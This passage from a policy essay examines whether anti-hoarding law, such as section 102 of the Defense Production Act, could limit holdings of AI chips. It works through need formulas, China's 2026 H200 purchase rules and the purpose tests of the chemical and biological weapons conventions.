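The Second Circuit rejected this in January 2026. The judges found that most dictionaries define "accumulate" without reference to time, and that the opening phrase states the law's purpose without narrowing what it forbids. In their example, a shopper who buys 100 rolls of toilet paper in one trip has accumulated them just as she would have by buying one roll a day for 100 days.

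In July 2026, Bulloch asked the Supreme Court to review the decision. His lawyer argues in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (Gutman, 2026) that the appeals court extended a law against hoarding to people who do not hoard. He has a point about the resale clause, which is close to a ban on profiteering under the court's reading. His argument matters less for the need clause, because holding more than one reasonably needs is hoarding by most definitions.

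For a need test, the decision settles how quickly someone can accumulate, but it doesn't settle the period over which to measure their needs. The shopper with 100 rolls has far more than she needs this week, but perhaps about what she needs this year.

### The vagueness objection

The US Constitution requires criminal laws to give people fair notice of what they forbid. Topouzian argued that "prevailing market prices" was too vague to give such notice, because the Act does not specify a price or a permissible mark-up.

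A judge in the Northern District of Illinois disagreed. He found the phrase in 1,107 federal cases going back to 1894 and in at least 15 other federal statutes. He took it to mean the prices that established sellers charge in the relevant market, which anyone can find out with a little effort. The law also applies only to wilful breaches, so a seller who misjudged the market would not be punished. Courts usually judge vagueness on the facts of the case, so a defendant whose conduct is clearly illegal cannot escape liability by arguing that the law is unclear in other cases.

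Most of this reasoning is about prices. A dealer can look up what other sellers charge for a mask, but no published figure shows how many masks a particular business reasonably needs. One has to go back to an older law to see how a court might treat that question.

The Lever Act of 1917 regulated food and other necessities during the First World War. According to a 1950 congressional report cited by Gutman, the House of Representatives modelled its version of section 102 on the Lever Act's rules against hoarding. The 1917 Act treated necessities as hoarded if someone held more than their reasonable requirements for a reasonable time, or kept goods off the market to raise or lower the price unreasonably. It therefore tied need to a period of time but did not set the length of that period.

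Section 4 of the Act listed hoarding among many offences and exempted farmers from the section for their own produce. It also prohibited making "any unjust or unreasonable rate or charge" in dealing with necessities. In 1919 Congress added penalties of up to two years in prison and a $5,000 fine. Prosecutors then charged the Cohen Grocery Company of St. Louis with charging too much for sugar. One count was for selling about 50 pounds for $10.07, and the other was for selling a 100-pound bag for $19.50.

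In *United States v. L. Cohen Grocery Co.* (1921), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the words about unjust or unreasonable charges were unconstitutional. Chief Justice White wrote that they forbade "no specific or definite act", and that enforcing them would be like enforcing a law against any act harmful to the public interest that a judge and jury considered unreasonable. He added that the war did not suspend the constitutional right to know what one is accused of.

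As evidence, the Court printed a summary of how trial judges had tried to apply the clause. One judge told a grand jury that a dealer who bought shoes at $8 a pair, bought more of the same shoes at $12 after prices rose, and then sold them all at $18 was profiteering on the cheaper pairs. Another instructed a jury that a seller could charge the current market value plus handling costs and a reasonable profit, whatever the goods had originally cost, so a dealer who followed that instruction could be guilty under the first judge's reading.

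The Supreme Court's decision neither upheld nor struck down the Lever Act's ban on hoarding, including its need test. Cohen Grocery was not prosecuted for hoarding, and the Court ruled only on the words about rates and charges. Justice Pitney agreed with the result but thought that those words did not cover sale prices at all, partly because the Act dealt with prices elsewhere, including in its definition of hoarding.

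A need test is arguably more definite than a ban on unjust prices, because it refers to the holder's own requirements, which the holder knows better than anyone. A baker who uses ten sacks of flour a week can tell without a court that 5,000 sacks are too many. But judges could still disagree about moderate excesses, much as they did about the shoes. One might count only the flour the baker used last year, while another might include what he expects to use in a new shop.

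Later cases suggest that the answer depends on whether the trade has a settled standard. According to the Northern District of Illinois, the Supreme Court explained in a 1925 decision why it had struck down the wording on sugar prices but upheld a New York law against unreasonable rents. City property had a recognised value that was fairly stable and easy to find out, while sugar prices fluctuated in ways that dealers could not control or readily foresee. In 1973, an appeals court upheld another open-ended phrase, "current good manufacturing practice", because drug makers could find out what good practice was.

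By this reasoning, a need test for hospital masks is probably safe, because hospitals have years of records on how many they use. AI companies are more like the sugar dealers, since their demand for chips can change greatly in a year, and two companies in the same business may disagree about whether they need ten thousand chips or a hundred thousand.

### Measuring excess against normal stock

The Philippine Price Act avoids some of these arguments by comparing a trader's current stock with the trader's own usual past inventory. If the stock exceeds that level by a specified amount, the excess can serve as initial evidence of hoarding, and the trader can then explain it. A court can start by comparing two stock counts, without deciding how much the trader ought to need.

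Limiting stock to reasonable need is a sensible way to regulate a rice merchant. Merchants regularly sell and replace their rice, and people eat about as much of it this year as last year, so a merchant whose warehouse is suddenly much fuller than usual is probably waiting for the price to rise.

Measuring hoarding against a holder's normal stock would work badly for AI chips. A start-up that grows from 100 chips to 300 because it has found its first large customer would have tripled its normal stock without hoarding anything. An established company that has always kept 100,000 chips, half of them idle, would have no excess. In a growing industry, such a baseline would restrict newcomers most and protect anyone who had stocked up before the law was passed.

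Chips also differ from rice and masks because using them does not use them up. A hospital's need for masks grows in proportion to the number of days it has to cover, but a company that runs 1,000 chips every day for a year needs only 1,000 chips. The company needs enough chips for its peak use, so if that peak lasts one month a year, some of them will be idle for the other eleven. A rule for chips therefore needs to specify a period to determine which peaks count, rather than to calculate total use.

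### If the President designated AI chips

The President could probably bring AI chips under section 102. This is an inference from the Act's wording, since the 2020 designations covered only medical goods. HHS's notice quotes the Act's definition of "materials", which includes components, products and "items of supply", and a chip is all three. Scarcity would not be hard to show either, as long as TSMC's most advanced capacity falls far short of demand.

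The section also has to be in force. Congress has to keep renewing the Act, and a guide by two lawyers, Madsen and Williams (2023), gives the latest expiry date as 30 September 2025. *Trump Wields Defense Production Act to Promote Fossil Fuels* (Dodge and Tucker, 2026) reports that the Department of Energy invoked the Act in March 2026 to make an oil company restart production and a pipeline in California. Officials evidently regarded at least part of the Act as current, but a prosecutor would have to show that section 102 itself was in force.

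Any designation would have to define an AI chip so that it doesn't cover every gaming card. The obvious method is to set a minimum speed, such as a total processing performance (TPP) score. This is a fixed threshold, but it determines which chips the rule covers, not how many a company may hold.

Prosecutors would next have to prove that the company accumulated chips after the President designated them. Section 102 forbids accumulating designated materials, so a company that already owned 100,000 chips before the designation would probably not break the law by keeping them. The section would therefore limit further purchases more than total holdings.

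Rented chips are harder to fit into the text. The definition of materials includes services ancillary to using a product, and HHS included sterilisation services in its 2020 list. A government lawyer could argue that cloud computing is such a service and that a company accumulates it by reserving capacity years ahead, but a court might find this unconvincing.

The central question would be whether the purchases exceeded the reasonable demands of the company's business. Suppose a company has 20,000 chips and has never used more than 12,000 at once. After the designation, it buys 10,000 more, bringing its total to 30,000, to prepare for a training run that will start in nine months and require 15,000 chips beyond those used for its existing work.

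If the company's reasonable demands are measured by its past use, it needs 12,000 chips and all of the new ones are excess. If they include work planned for the coming year, it needs 27,000 and has 3,000 too many. If they include only work that starts within six months, the training run does not count and the company again needs 12,000. Section 102 doesn't specify which measure applies. A company could also plan a larger training run so that its existing chips no longer count as excess.

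Even a clear excess would not be enough to convict, because prosecutors would have to prove the breach was wilful. A chief executive who honestly expected demand to triple could be badly wrong without having committed a crime. The easiest company to convict would be one that left thousands of chips in boxes while its own forecasts showed no use for them.

The resale clause would be simpler to enforce, but it would cover different people. It would apply to a broker who bought up chips during a shortage to sell at twice what established dealers charge, but not to an AI company that kept its chips to train models. Barr's 2020 policy of leaving alone businesses that stock up for their own operations would have exempted almost every large holder of AI hardware.

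The Act's maximum fine would hardly matter to a large company, since it is about a third of the 2025 price of one H100. General sentencing law might allow a larger fine based on what the company gained, but the gain from having spare computing power is hard to calculate. Prison might deter executives more, if prosecutors could prove who had acted wilfully.

Section 102 addresses only scarcity. Under an order like the one of 2020, officials would have to withdraw the designation of chips once factories caught up with demand. Companies could then buy as many chips as they liked, at a time when more were available. The rule is therefore suited to sharing out a limited supply, but not to preventing dangerous AI development.

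### Writing a need test for chips

A legislator could keep the structure of section 102 and fill in what it leaves open. The table gives one possible version, with illustrative numbers.

| Part of the test | Section 102 | A version for AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Designated good | Any material the President lists | Chips above a stated speed, in a list that expires unless renewed |
| Baseline | "Reasonable demands" | The most chips the holder has kept busy at once, plus those needed for funded projects |
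| Period | None | Use in the past 12 months and projects starting in the next six |
| Intent | Wilful breach | None for an order to sell or rent out the excess; wilfulness for a crime |
| Notice | Publication of the list | Publication, then a written warning to the holder with the regulator's calculation |
| Penalty | Up to $10,000 and a year in prison | A charge for each excess chip |

The baseline in this version counts only funded projects, so a company could not justify a purchase with an unfunded plan. It would still favour companies with rich investors. It would also reward companies for keeping chips busy with pointless work, which a regulator could rule out only by checking what the chips were doing.

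The vagueness problem would be smaller if the order to release hardware were separate from the crime of hoarding. American courts usually accept vaguer wording in business regulations that don't carry prison terms. A regulator could then order a company to rent out 3,000 chips without proving that anyone had acted in bad faith, and the company could challenge the calculation in court before paying anything.

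A written warning would also make it easier to prosecute a company that ignored it. Topouzian could not easily claim to have misunderstood the law after the FBI had told him that his prices were too high. Similarly, a company might reasonably be unsure how many chips section 102 allows, but not after a regulator had told it in writing that it had 3,000 more than it needed. The warning would contain a specific number, as a fixed threshold does, but the regulator would calculate it from that company's recent use and plans.

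The fine for each chip would have to exceed what the company gains by keeping it. In a shortage, that gain includes depriving competitors of chips, which may be worth more than the chip itself. An order to sell or rent out the excess addresses this more directly than a fine, because it transfers the chips to someone who can use them.

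## Whether need for computing power can be measured

Before a regulator can order a company to give up 3,000 excess chips, it must work out how many chips the company needs. For a simple online service the calculation is short, but several inputs are estimates, and reasonable estimates can lead to answers that differ by a factor of three. For a company trying to build the best AI model in the world, the calculation may have no answer.

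### A formula for need

The first input is the workload, meaning the number of operations a second that the holder's work takes at its busiest. Dividing it by the speed that a chip achieves in practice gives the number of chips the work occupies. The holder also needs spares, because chips fail, and enough extra to cover growth until new chips can arrive:

N = W / (S × u) × (1 + r) × (1 + g)ᴸ

Here W is the workload, S is a chip's theoretical speed and u is its utilisation, the share of that speed it achieves. The ratio of spare chips to chips in use is r, g is the yearly growth in the workload, and L is the wait in years for new chips.

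Hospitals and shops use a similar rule for their stock. In standard inventory theory, a buyer keeps enough to cover expected demand until the next delivery, plus a safety stock in case demand is higher or the delivery is late. Chips are not used up the way a hospital's masks are, so a company with steady demand can wait nine months for a delivery with no extra chips except replacements for those that fail. Beyond that, it needs more only to cover growth in demand during the wait.

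Suppose a company's service has to perform 10¹⁸ operations a second. A language model with 100 billion parameters takes about 200 billion operations to produce each token (a word or part of one), so the service would produce roughly 5 million tokens a second. An H100 chip can theoretically perform about 990 trillion operations a second. Suppose also that the company keeps 15% spares and waits nine months for new chips. Its utilisation and growth must still be estimated.

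| | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Utilisation | 40% | 20% |
| Yearly growth | 50% | Threefold |
| H100s for today's work | 2,530 | 5,050 |
| With 15% spares | 2,900 | 5,810 |
| Growth over nine months | 1.36 times | 2.28 times |
| H100s needed | about 3,900 | about 13,200 |

A company could defend either column. Meta reported a utilisation of 38% to 43% when it trained its largest Llama 3 model in 2024, so 40% is realistic for well-run training. Utilisation is often lower in services that answer users' questions, because a chip producing text one token at a time spends much of its time waiting for data from its memory. Growth of 50% a year would be fast in most industries, but a company would have to triple its computing power every year to match the growth CNAS considered for American computing power.

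If the company already holds 10,000 chips, it has about 6,000 too many by the low estimate and 3,000 too few by the high one. The arithmetic in both columns is correct, so a regulator would have to decide whose forecast to believe.

Some of the inputs also depend on the company's own choices. If the regulator divides by the utilisation the company actually achieves, a company with bad software gets a bigger allowance, and one that rewrites its software to run twice as fast loses half its allowance. The regulator could instead use a standard figure for each kind of work, perhaps the median among similar companies. That would remove the reward for waste, but the figure would need regular updating, and the largest developers may have too few similar companies for comparison.

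The estimate also depends on the wait for new chips. If that wait grows from nine months to eighteen, the high estimate rises from 13,200 chips to about 30,000, even though the company has no more customers. A shortage lengthens the wait, so the formula lets fast-growing companies hold the most chips when they are hardest to get, and these companies' orders then make the shortage worse.

Buyers in a shortage also have a reason to order more than they want, because a seller who can fill only a third of its orders may divide its stock in proportion to order size. In December 2025, Reuters' sources put Chinese orders for Nvidia's H200 chips at more than two million, against an inventory of 700,000, according to The Standard's *Chinas customs agents told Nvidias H200 chips are not permitted sources say*. Nobody outside the companies that placed the orders can tell how much of the two million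 was real need. How far ahead a holder may plan is therefore one of the most important choices in a need test.

### How much safety is reasonable

The 15% allowance for spares covers broken chips, but a company's forecast may also be wrong. The standard answer in inventory theory is to hold enough to meet demand with probability C / (C + D), where C is the cost of being one unit short and D is the cost of having one unit too many.

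Suppose a company expects to need 10,000 chips next year, and its forecast is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3,000. If being a chip short costs it three times as much as having a chip idle, it should hold enough chips for a 75% chance of meeting its need, which is about 12,000. If being short costs 99 times as much, it should hold enough for a 99% chance, which is about 17,000. An AI developer that believes a six-month delay would lose it the market might sincerely give the higher ratio, and the textbook rule would then justify holding about 7,000 more chips than it expects to use.

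In a shortage, a chip that one company leaves idle is unavailable to others, but the company's calculation omits this harm because it does not pay for it. A regulator could add the harm to D. In the second example, raising the cost of an idle chip from 1 to 33 brings the probability back to 3/4 and the stock back to 12,000. This is a fairly principled way to decide what "reasonable" means, and it makes the test stricter in a shortage and looser in a glut, as a rule against hoarding should be. But someone has to estimate the harm to other buyers, and a figure of 33 is no easier to establish than 15%.

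### Idle chips

Instead of using forecasts, a regulator could look for chips that run no work at all or have never been switched on. Utilisation figures don't always identify these chips, because utilisation can mean either the share of time a chip is busy or the share of its theoretical speed it achieves. A chip can be busy all day and still achieve only 40% of its theoretical speed, as Meta's did, and Meta could not have lent the other 60% to somebody else.

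Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in late 2025 that the company had chips in stock that it could not plug in because it lacked buildings with enough power. These chips are hard to classify under the formula, because Microsoft had customers for them but could not yet use them. Buying chips before the power is ready is sensible planning if the power is three months away and a new order of chips would take nine. But if the power is three years away, the company is mostly keeping the chips from others, and they will be out of date before it turns them on.

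The largest known stock of unused chips is in Hong Kong, where about 600,000 H200s are idle because Beijing has not approved their import, rather than because of a lack of electricity, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. At the reported price of around $27,000 each, they would be worth about $16 billion. Chinese regulators have told companies that they may use H200s in Hong Kong, but the city is short of power and data centres, as Goel explains in *China allows limited Nvidia H200 shipments*. An H200 uses roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of server and cooling power, so running all 600,000 would take about 840 megawatts.

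Chinese companies, meanwhile, badly wanted chips. CNA reports that by the end of October 2026, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) on the unofficial market in mainland China, around three times its price a year earlier. Each chip, with its share of the server, therefore cost over $110,000. A large idle stock is poor evidence that nobody needs the chips.

Electrical power gives a regulator a useful check on large claims of need. An H100 draws about as much power as an H200, so the low estimate of 3,900 chips would need about 5.5 megawatts and the high estimate of 13,200 would need about 18. If the company has a contract for 8 megawatts and no prospect of more within the year, it cannot run more than about 5,700 chips, whatever growth it forecasts. Grid connections are slow to arrange and hard to fake. But they show how many chips a company can run, which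 may be far more than it needs, and the companies with the most chips usually have the most power as well.

### Whether need has a limit

These difficulties concern the inputs to the formula. A deeper objection is that for some companies the workload itself has no natural size. It goes roughly as follows:

1. A person's need for food is limited by how much they can eat.
2. An AI developer can always turn more computing power into a better model.
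3. A need test lets each holder keep whatever its activity requires.
4. So a need test puts no ceiling on what an AI developer may hold.

The first premise is true of households, but laws against hoarding also cover merchants, and a merchant can always sell more flour by opening more shops. His need is still limited by how much his customers can eat. Many holders of AI hardware have needs that are limited in a similar way. A hospital with 500 scans to read each day needs enough chips to read 500 scans. It could run a larger model on each scan, or run several models and compare them, but beyond some point the extra computing would not change any diagnosis.

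The second premise, which sets developers apart, is close to true as a technical claim. Larger training runs have kept producing better models, although each further improvement takes many times more computation than the last. A developer will eventually run out of money, power or useful data, but none of these limits its need for computing power. A developer with more money buys more chips, and a rule that lets it do so does not limit how much hardware it can hold.

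Whether need can be measured depends largely on what "requires" means in the third premise. A company requires chips for some purpose, and the number is finite once that purpose is fixed. Training a copy of last year's model takes a known amount of computation, but the amount needed to train "the best model in the world" depends on what rivals do. Suppose two developers each have 100,000 chips, and each believes that it needs 10% more than the other. The first buys 10,000, the second then needs 121,000, and after ten such purchases the larger holding is about 260,000. Each developer can prove its need at every step, and no pair of holdings would give both of them enough.

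The objection therefore holds for developers who compete to build the most capable models, the holders that anyone worried about dangerous AI most wants to limit. It doesn't hold for hospitals, banks or most cloud customers. A need test would still forbid leading developers from holding some chips, such as those they have no means of running. But this would do little to limit a company planning a dangerous training run, because it intends to use every chip it has.

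### Past use, plans and excluded activities

A regulator could measure a company's need by its use in the previous year, which does not grow with the company's ambitions. But a company held to last year's use could never grow, so the regulator would have to add an allowance for growth, and each year's use would become the next year's baseline. With an allowance of 50% a year, a company with 10,000 chips could hold about 76,000 after five years. The rule would limit how fast a company accumulates hardware but not how much it can eventually hold. That might be enough to keep one company from buying up a year's supply. The growth allowance is also a fixed number that someone has to choose.

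Another reply is to make each company declare a plan stating how many chips it wants, for what work and for how long. The regulator could later check whether the company did the work. This makes exaggeration riskier, because a company that claims 15,000 chips for a six-month training run and then leaves them idle has given the regulator evidence against itself. The objection still stands, though, because the company chooses the size of the run. If a company plans a training run on a million chips, the regulator can check that the run takes that many, but it has no grounds under the formula to refuse.

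Plans are also useful only if officials check them well. Cybernews' *Nvidia H200 chips approved for Chinese firms linked to sanctioned entities* recounts a New York Times investigation of New Matrix, a Chinese company that passed the US Commerce Department's review of H200 buyers. The building at its address was empty, with no office equipment, and the property managers had no record of the company. Two analysts thought it might be a front for firms connected to a private equity company under US trade restrictions. The American review was about security rather than need, but officials cannot judge how many chips a buyer needs if they do not know whether it has an office.

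The remaining reply is to exclude some activities from what counts as need. A regulator might decide that training runs above a certain size do not count. A developer with 100,000 chips, of which 60,000 serve customers and 40,000 are for an excluded run, would then have to give up 40,000. This reply is the only one of the three that could help against dangerous development, because it lets the regulator refuse chips to a company that would use them.

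It has two weaknesses. The first is that chips that serve customers can also train models, for instance at night when demand is lower, so the regulator would still have to watch how the remaining 60,000 were used. The second is that the number of chips needed to serve customers can grow without any new customers. Many current models give better answers if they reason at length first. If the service in the earlier example let its model write ten times as much before each answer, its low estimate would rise from 3,900 chips to 39,000. To prevent this, the regulator would have to decide how good an answer customers need. It would then be judging which purposes deserve chips, and it might do better to write those purposes into the rule.

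### China's instruction to buy only when necessary

China's government has come closer than any other to applying a need test to AI chips. During 2026 it let companies buy Nvidia's H200 chip only if they could show they needed it. The test applied to purchases of one foreign product rather than to everything a company held, and officials seem to have used it mainly to protect Chinese chipmakers. Almost everything known about the test comes from unnamed sources, and the reports sometimes conflict.

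President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell H200s to China. The Decoder's *China reportedly tightens Nvidia H200 restrictions, limits purchases to special cases* (2026) reported on 7 January, citing The Information, that the Chinese government had ordered companies to stop buying H200s temporarily because it did not want them to stockpile the chips too early. Officials were considering a quota that would require H200 buyers to also buy a set percentage of Chinese AI chips. The next day, it cited a Bloomberg report that China was likely to approve purchases for commercial use within the quarter, but not for the military, government agencies, state-owned companies or critical infrastructure. Alibaba and ByteDance were each ready to order more than 200,000.

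On 13 January officials summoned technology companies to meetings and told them not to buy H200s "unless necessary", according to a Reuters report carried by The Standard. The same week, customs authorities told their agents that the chips could not enter the country. One of Reuters' sources said the wording was so severe that it was "basically a ban for now". The sources said that officials gave no reasons and did not indicate whether the measure was temporary.

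Nobody explained what "necessary" meant. Kachwala reports for Reuters that The Information described the directive as "deliberately vague" and gave university research as an example of the special circumstances in which the government would approve a purchase. The Decoder suggested that the vagueness would let officials relax the restriction later if Chinese AI models fell too far behind.

Two days after the meetings, Nikkei Asia cited sources who said the government was drafting rules on the total volume of advanced AI chips that companies could buy from foreign makers, according to Business Recorder's *China drafting purchase rules for Nvidia H200 chips, Nikkei Asia reports* (2026). The rules would have allowed some sales instead of banning them all. Reuters could not verify the report.

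By 28 January the government had apparently changed course. TRT World's *China approves first Nvidia H200 chip imports as Beijing recalibrates AI policy* (2026) relays a Reuters report that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had approval to buy a combined total of more than 400,000 H200s, and that other companies were waiting for the next round of approvals. The criteria for approval were unknown. A day later, *China greenlights initial Nvidia H200 orders under 70:30 purchase ratio* (2026), from the regulatory news service MLex, reported that buyers had to keep a fixed 70:30 ratio of Nvidia products to Chinese chips. If the ratio counts chips, a company that bought 200,000 H200s would also have to buy about 86,000 Chinese chips. If it counts money or computing power, that number could be very different.

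The Standard's *China conditionally approves DeepSeek to buy Nvidias H200 chips* cites Reuters' sources as saying that DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI start-up, had also received approval. The sources said that the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, was still working out the conditions on all four companies' approvals, and they did not describe a settled ratio. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said that his company had not heard of any approval. MLex may have learned of a condition before it was final, or of one proposal among several.

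The same confusion continued into the spring. In March a source told Reuters that Beijing had approved many buyers, and Huang said Nvidia had received orders from them, but a source at a Chinese company did not know whether the government had given final approval, according to LexisNexis' *Chinese authorities approve Nvidia’s H200 AI chip sales, source says*. By mid-May the United States had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, but Nvidia had delivered none. The Next Web's *US clears H200 sales to 10 Chinese firms* reports that buyers were holding back because Beijing had told them earlier in the year to pause their orders.

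### From July to the end of shipments

In July, Chinese officials told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others that they could buy some H200s if they first stated how many they needed and why, according to a report by The Information relayed in The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). The government was still deciding on a total, which might be below 200,000, less than half of what three companies had reportedly received approval for in January.

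To answer the "why" in the question, companies had to explain why a Chinese chip would not do, as Feng (2026) reports in *Game-changer?*. According to CNA, the permission was for training models, and the government wanted companies to give priority to Chinese processors for inference, the work of running finished models. Inference therefore mostly did not count as a need for Nvidia chips. Analysts Feng quotes saw the policy as a way to relieve a shortage of computing power for training while Chinese chipmakers caught up.

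*US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reports that H200 deliveries to China were still negligible in mid-July, although more buyers had licences. On 19 August, Goel summarised a Financial Times report that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s in recent weeks, and that a few other companies might soon get approval for similar amounts. Each purchase needed separate approval from the NDRC.

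Even the American limit is uncertain in these reports. Goel gives it as 100,000 chips per buyer when citing the Financial Times and 75,000 when citing Reuters. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) also gives 100,000, and adds that most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland. On either figure, Beijing allowed far fewer chips than Washington did.

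In November, CNA's sources said that several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s and that Beijing still had not approved imports in large volumes. Nvidia then announced on 17 November that it was no longer shipping H200s or other licensed chips of the same generation to China, after selling $2.4 billion of them there in the quarter to late October. It gave no reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. If all of those sales had been H200s at $27,000 each, Nvidia would have sold about 89,000 chips, but it did not separate the H200 from its other products, according to Financial Express.

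On 23 November a reporter asked China's foreign ministry whether China was negotiating to buy the less advanced chips the US was willing to sell. The spokesman replied only that China had already made its position on US export controls clear, according to Global Times' *China reiterates stance on US export controls after Trump’s chip remarks*. The NDRC's approvals may still be in force, but companies have little to apply for while Nvidia is not shipping.

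### A need test with another aim

The formula gives the number of chips that a workload takes, whoever makes them, while the Chinese test was whether a company could manage without Nvidia's. A developer could prove that its work required 100,000 chips and still get none from Nvidia if officials thought that Huawei's would do. The episode therefore provides little evidence about whether a regulator can measure a company's total need. It is better evidence of what happens when a government makes necessity a condition without defining it.

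Officials could tighten or relax the policy without changing its wording. Under the word "necessary", they allowed almost nothing in January, 400,000 chips two weeks later according to some reports, and nothing in practice by May. This flexibility was arguably useful, because the government did not know how quickly Chinese chipmakers would improve or how badly developers would suffer, and a number chosen in January would probably have been wrong by July. But Alibaba and ByteDance had been ready to order more than 200,000 chips each, and neither could have worked out from the word "necessary" whether it would get all of them or none.

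An undefined test can be stricter than a low cap when companies fear the regulator. A company can safely buy 10,000 chips under a cap of 10,000, but if officials tell it not to buy chips "unless necessary" and won't explain what that means, it can safely buy none. Chinese companies received no chips for the first several months. An American company might have challenged the rule in court as too vague. None of the reports mentions a Chinese company challenging the directive.

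When chips did arrive, officials seem to have allocated them in convenient batches rather than by measured need. ByteDance and Tencent have different workloads, yet each received about 10,000 chips, as did several other companies. Officials may have calculated each company's need and reached the same figure every time, but that is less likely. The other reported measures, the 70:30 ratio and the possible total of 200,000, were also unrelated to any particular buyer's work. Officials who started with an undefined need seem to have ended up rationing by number anyway, without publishing the numbers.

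Outsiders can't easily judge whether the policy achieved its real aim. It kept most H200s out of the mainland, which presumably helped Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers. The Information reported in January that the worry was stockpiling, but the policy limited only imports, not what companies held elsewhere, and hundreds of thousands of chips for Chinese customers piled up just across the customs border.

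It does not limit what they rent, either. According to Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash*, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that by the end of 2027 China would get nearly a third of its advanced computing power by renting data centres abroad and another 7% from smuggled chips. A company that gets most of its computing power in these ways can truthfully tell the NDRC that it needs few imported chips.

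Companies also found substitutes that the test did not cover. In October Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which are less powerful and comply with US export rules, at a combined list price of over $35 billion. Three of the largest potential customers of Chinese chipmakers were therefore still buying from Nvidia, despite the effort to protect those chipmakers from the H200.

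## Limits by purpose

A regulator that refuses to accept large training runs as a reason to need chips is already judging what chips are for. The Biological Weapons Convention and the Chemical Weapons Convention have applied this kind of judgment to germs and poisons for decades. They let a country hold these materials for permitted purposes, in types and quantities that fit those purposes, and ban all other holdings.

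### The general purpose criterion

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, defines a toxic chemical as any chemical whose action on living things can cause death, temporary incapacity or permanent harm. Under Article II, every toxic chemical is a weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose. This exemption applies only "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". Permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine, protection against chemical weapons and law enforcement. Arms control specialists call this test the general purpose criterion.

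Under the words about types and quantities, claiming a permitted purpose is not enough. Suppose a factory owner has 500 tonnes of phosgene, a gas that killed thousands of soldiers in the First World War, and says he uses it to make plastics, which is a permitted purpose. If his plant can use only five tonnes a year, he has a century's supply. An inspector can work that out from the size of the plant without knowing what the owner plans.

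A closed list of forbidden chemicals would have banned useful substances and missed weapons not yet discovered. Factories need phosgene, for example, to make foams and shatterproof plastics. A list written in 1925, when the Geneva Protocol banned the use of poison gas in war, would have contained no nerve agents, because a German chemist discovered the first one in 1936 while looking for insecticides.

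Unlisted chemicals have also been used as weapons since the convention came into force. Soviet chemists developed the Novichok nerve agents in secret, and the agents were not on any of the convention's lists when attackers used one in the English city of Salisbury in 2018. It was still a chemical weapon, because attempted murder is not a permitted purpose. Chlorine remains unlisted because the world uses enormous amounts of it to treat water and make plastics. But a cylinder of chlorine dropped on a town is a chemical weapon, and the convention's investigators have attributed several such attacks to the Syrian air force.

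### Numbers for the most dangerous chemicals

The Chemical Weapons Convention's lists, called Schedules, determine which chemicals get closer supervision, not which ones count as weapons. Schedule 1 is the strictest and covers chemicals with a history as weapons and few other uses.

| Chemical | Schedule | Peaceful use | Number in the treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarin | 1 | Research on antidotes and protective equipment | One tonne per country, for all Schedule 1 chemicals together |
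| Thiodiglycol | 2 | Inks and dyes | Governments declare plants that make or use more than one tonne a year |
| Phosgene | 3 | Plastics | Governments declare plants that make more than 30 tonnes a year |
| Chlorine | None | Water treatment, plastics | None |

The one-tonne ceiling applies at all times, and a country may not acquire more than a tonne in any year. The purpose test still applies below the ceiling, so a country may hold Schedule 1 chemicals only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, and only in amounts that it can justify. A country with 900 kilograms of sarin and a single small laboratory would break the treaty while staying below the ceiling.

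A fixed one-tonne limit works well for chemical agents, but for reasons that do not apply to chips. Laboratories work with grams or kilograms of nerve agent, while the United States declared a chemical stockpile of nearly 28,000 tonnes, so one tonne is plenty for research and far too little for an army. Sarin also doesn't become more poisonous as chemists learn more, so the limit negotiators agreed on in 1992 is still suitable. An ordinary online business, however, may hold more chips than a dangerous training run would take, and better algorithms let each chip do more every year.

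### A purpose test without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has a similar test. Article I bans countries from holding germs and toxins of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic [preventive, such as making vaccines], protective or other peaceful purposes". This test depends on whether a justification exists, whereas the chemical treaty also refers to the holder's intentions. It would probably suit chips better, because a company can justify its holdings with accounts and customer numbers, but inspectors can't examine its intentions.

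But the biological treaty specifies no quantities and has no inspectors, only a handful of administrative staff. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, by contrast, sends inspectors to declared chemical plants. Talks on adding inspections to the biological treaty failed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft. A country that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused may have a veto. The Soviet Union helped negotiate the treaty, ratified it, and secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history.

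A dispute with Iraq in the 1990s shows how much inspectors can add. After the Gulf War of 1991, the Security Council created a special commission to find and destroy Iraq's weapons. Its inspectors learned that in 1988 Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of growth medium, the nutrient in which laboratories grow bacteria. Iraqi officials said it was for diagnosing infections in hospitals, which would have been a peaceful purpose.

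The quantity made this hard to believe. Iraq's hospitals used less than 200 kilograms a year, so 39 tonnes would have lasted them nearly two centuries, and growth medium keeps for only a few years. The packaging was also wrong for hospitals, which buy small packets, since much of the medium had come in large drums. About 17 tonnes were missing. Officials said they had sent it to regional hospitals and that rioters had destroyed it there. In July 1995 Iraq admitted it had produced anthrax and botulinum toxin, partly at a plant it had declared as an animal feed factory.

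The criterion worked, but applying it took about four years and inspectors with exceptional powers, acting for a Security Council that had just authorised a war against the country. Even then, the excess proved only that the hospital story was false, and the inspectors still had to find out what the medium had been for.

### A cluster with two jobs

A similar rule for AI hardware would let a company hold chips only for permitted purposes, in types and quantities consistent with those purposes. It would work only if a regulator could list the permitted purposes, infer something about a company's purpose from the number of chips it holds, and check what the chips do. A cluster that serves users during the day and trains models at night makes all three harder.

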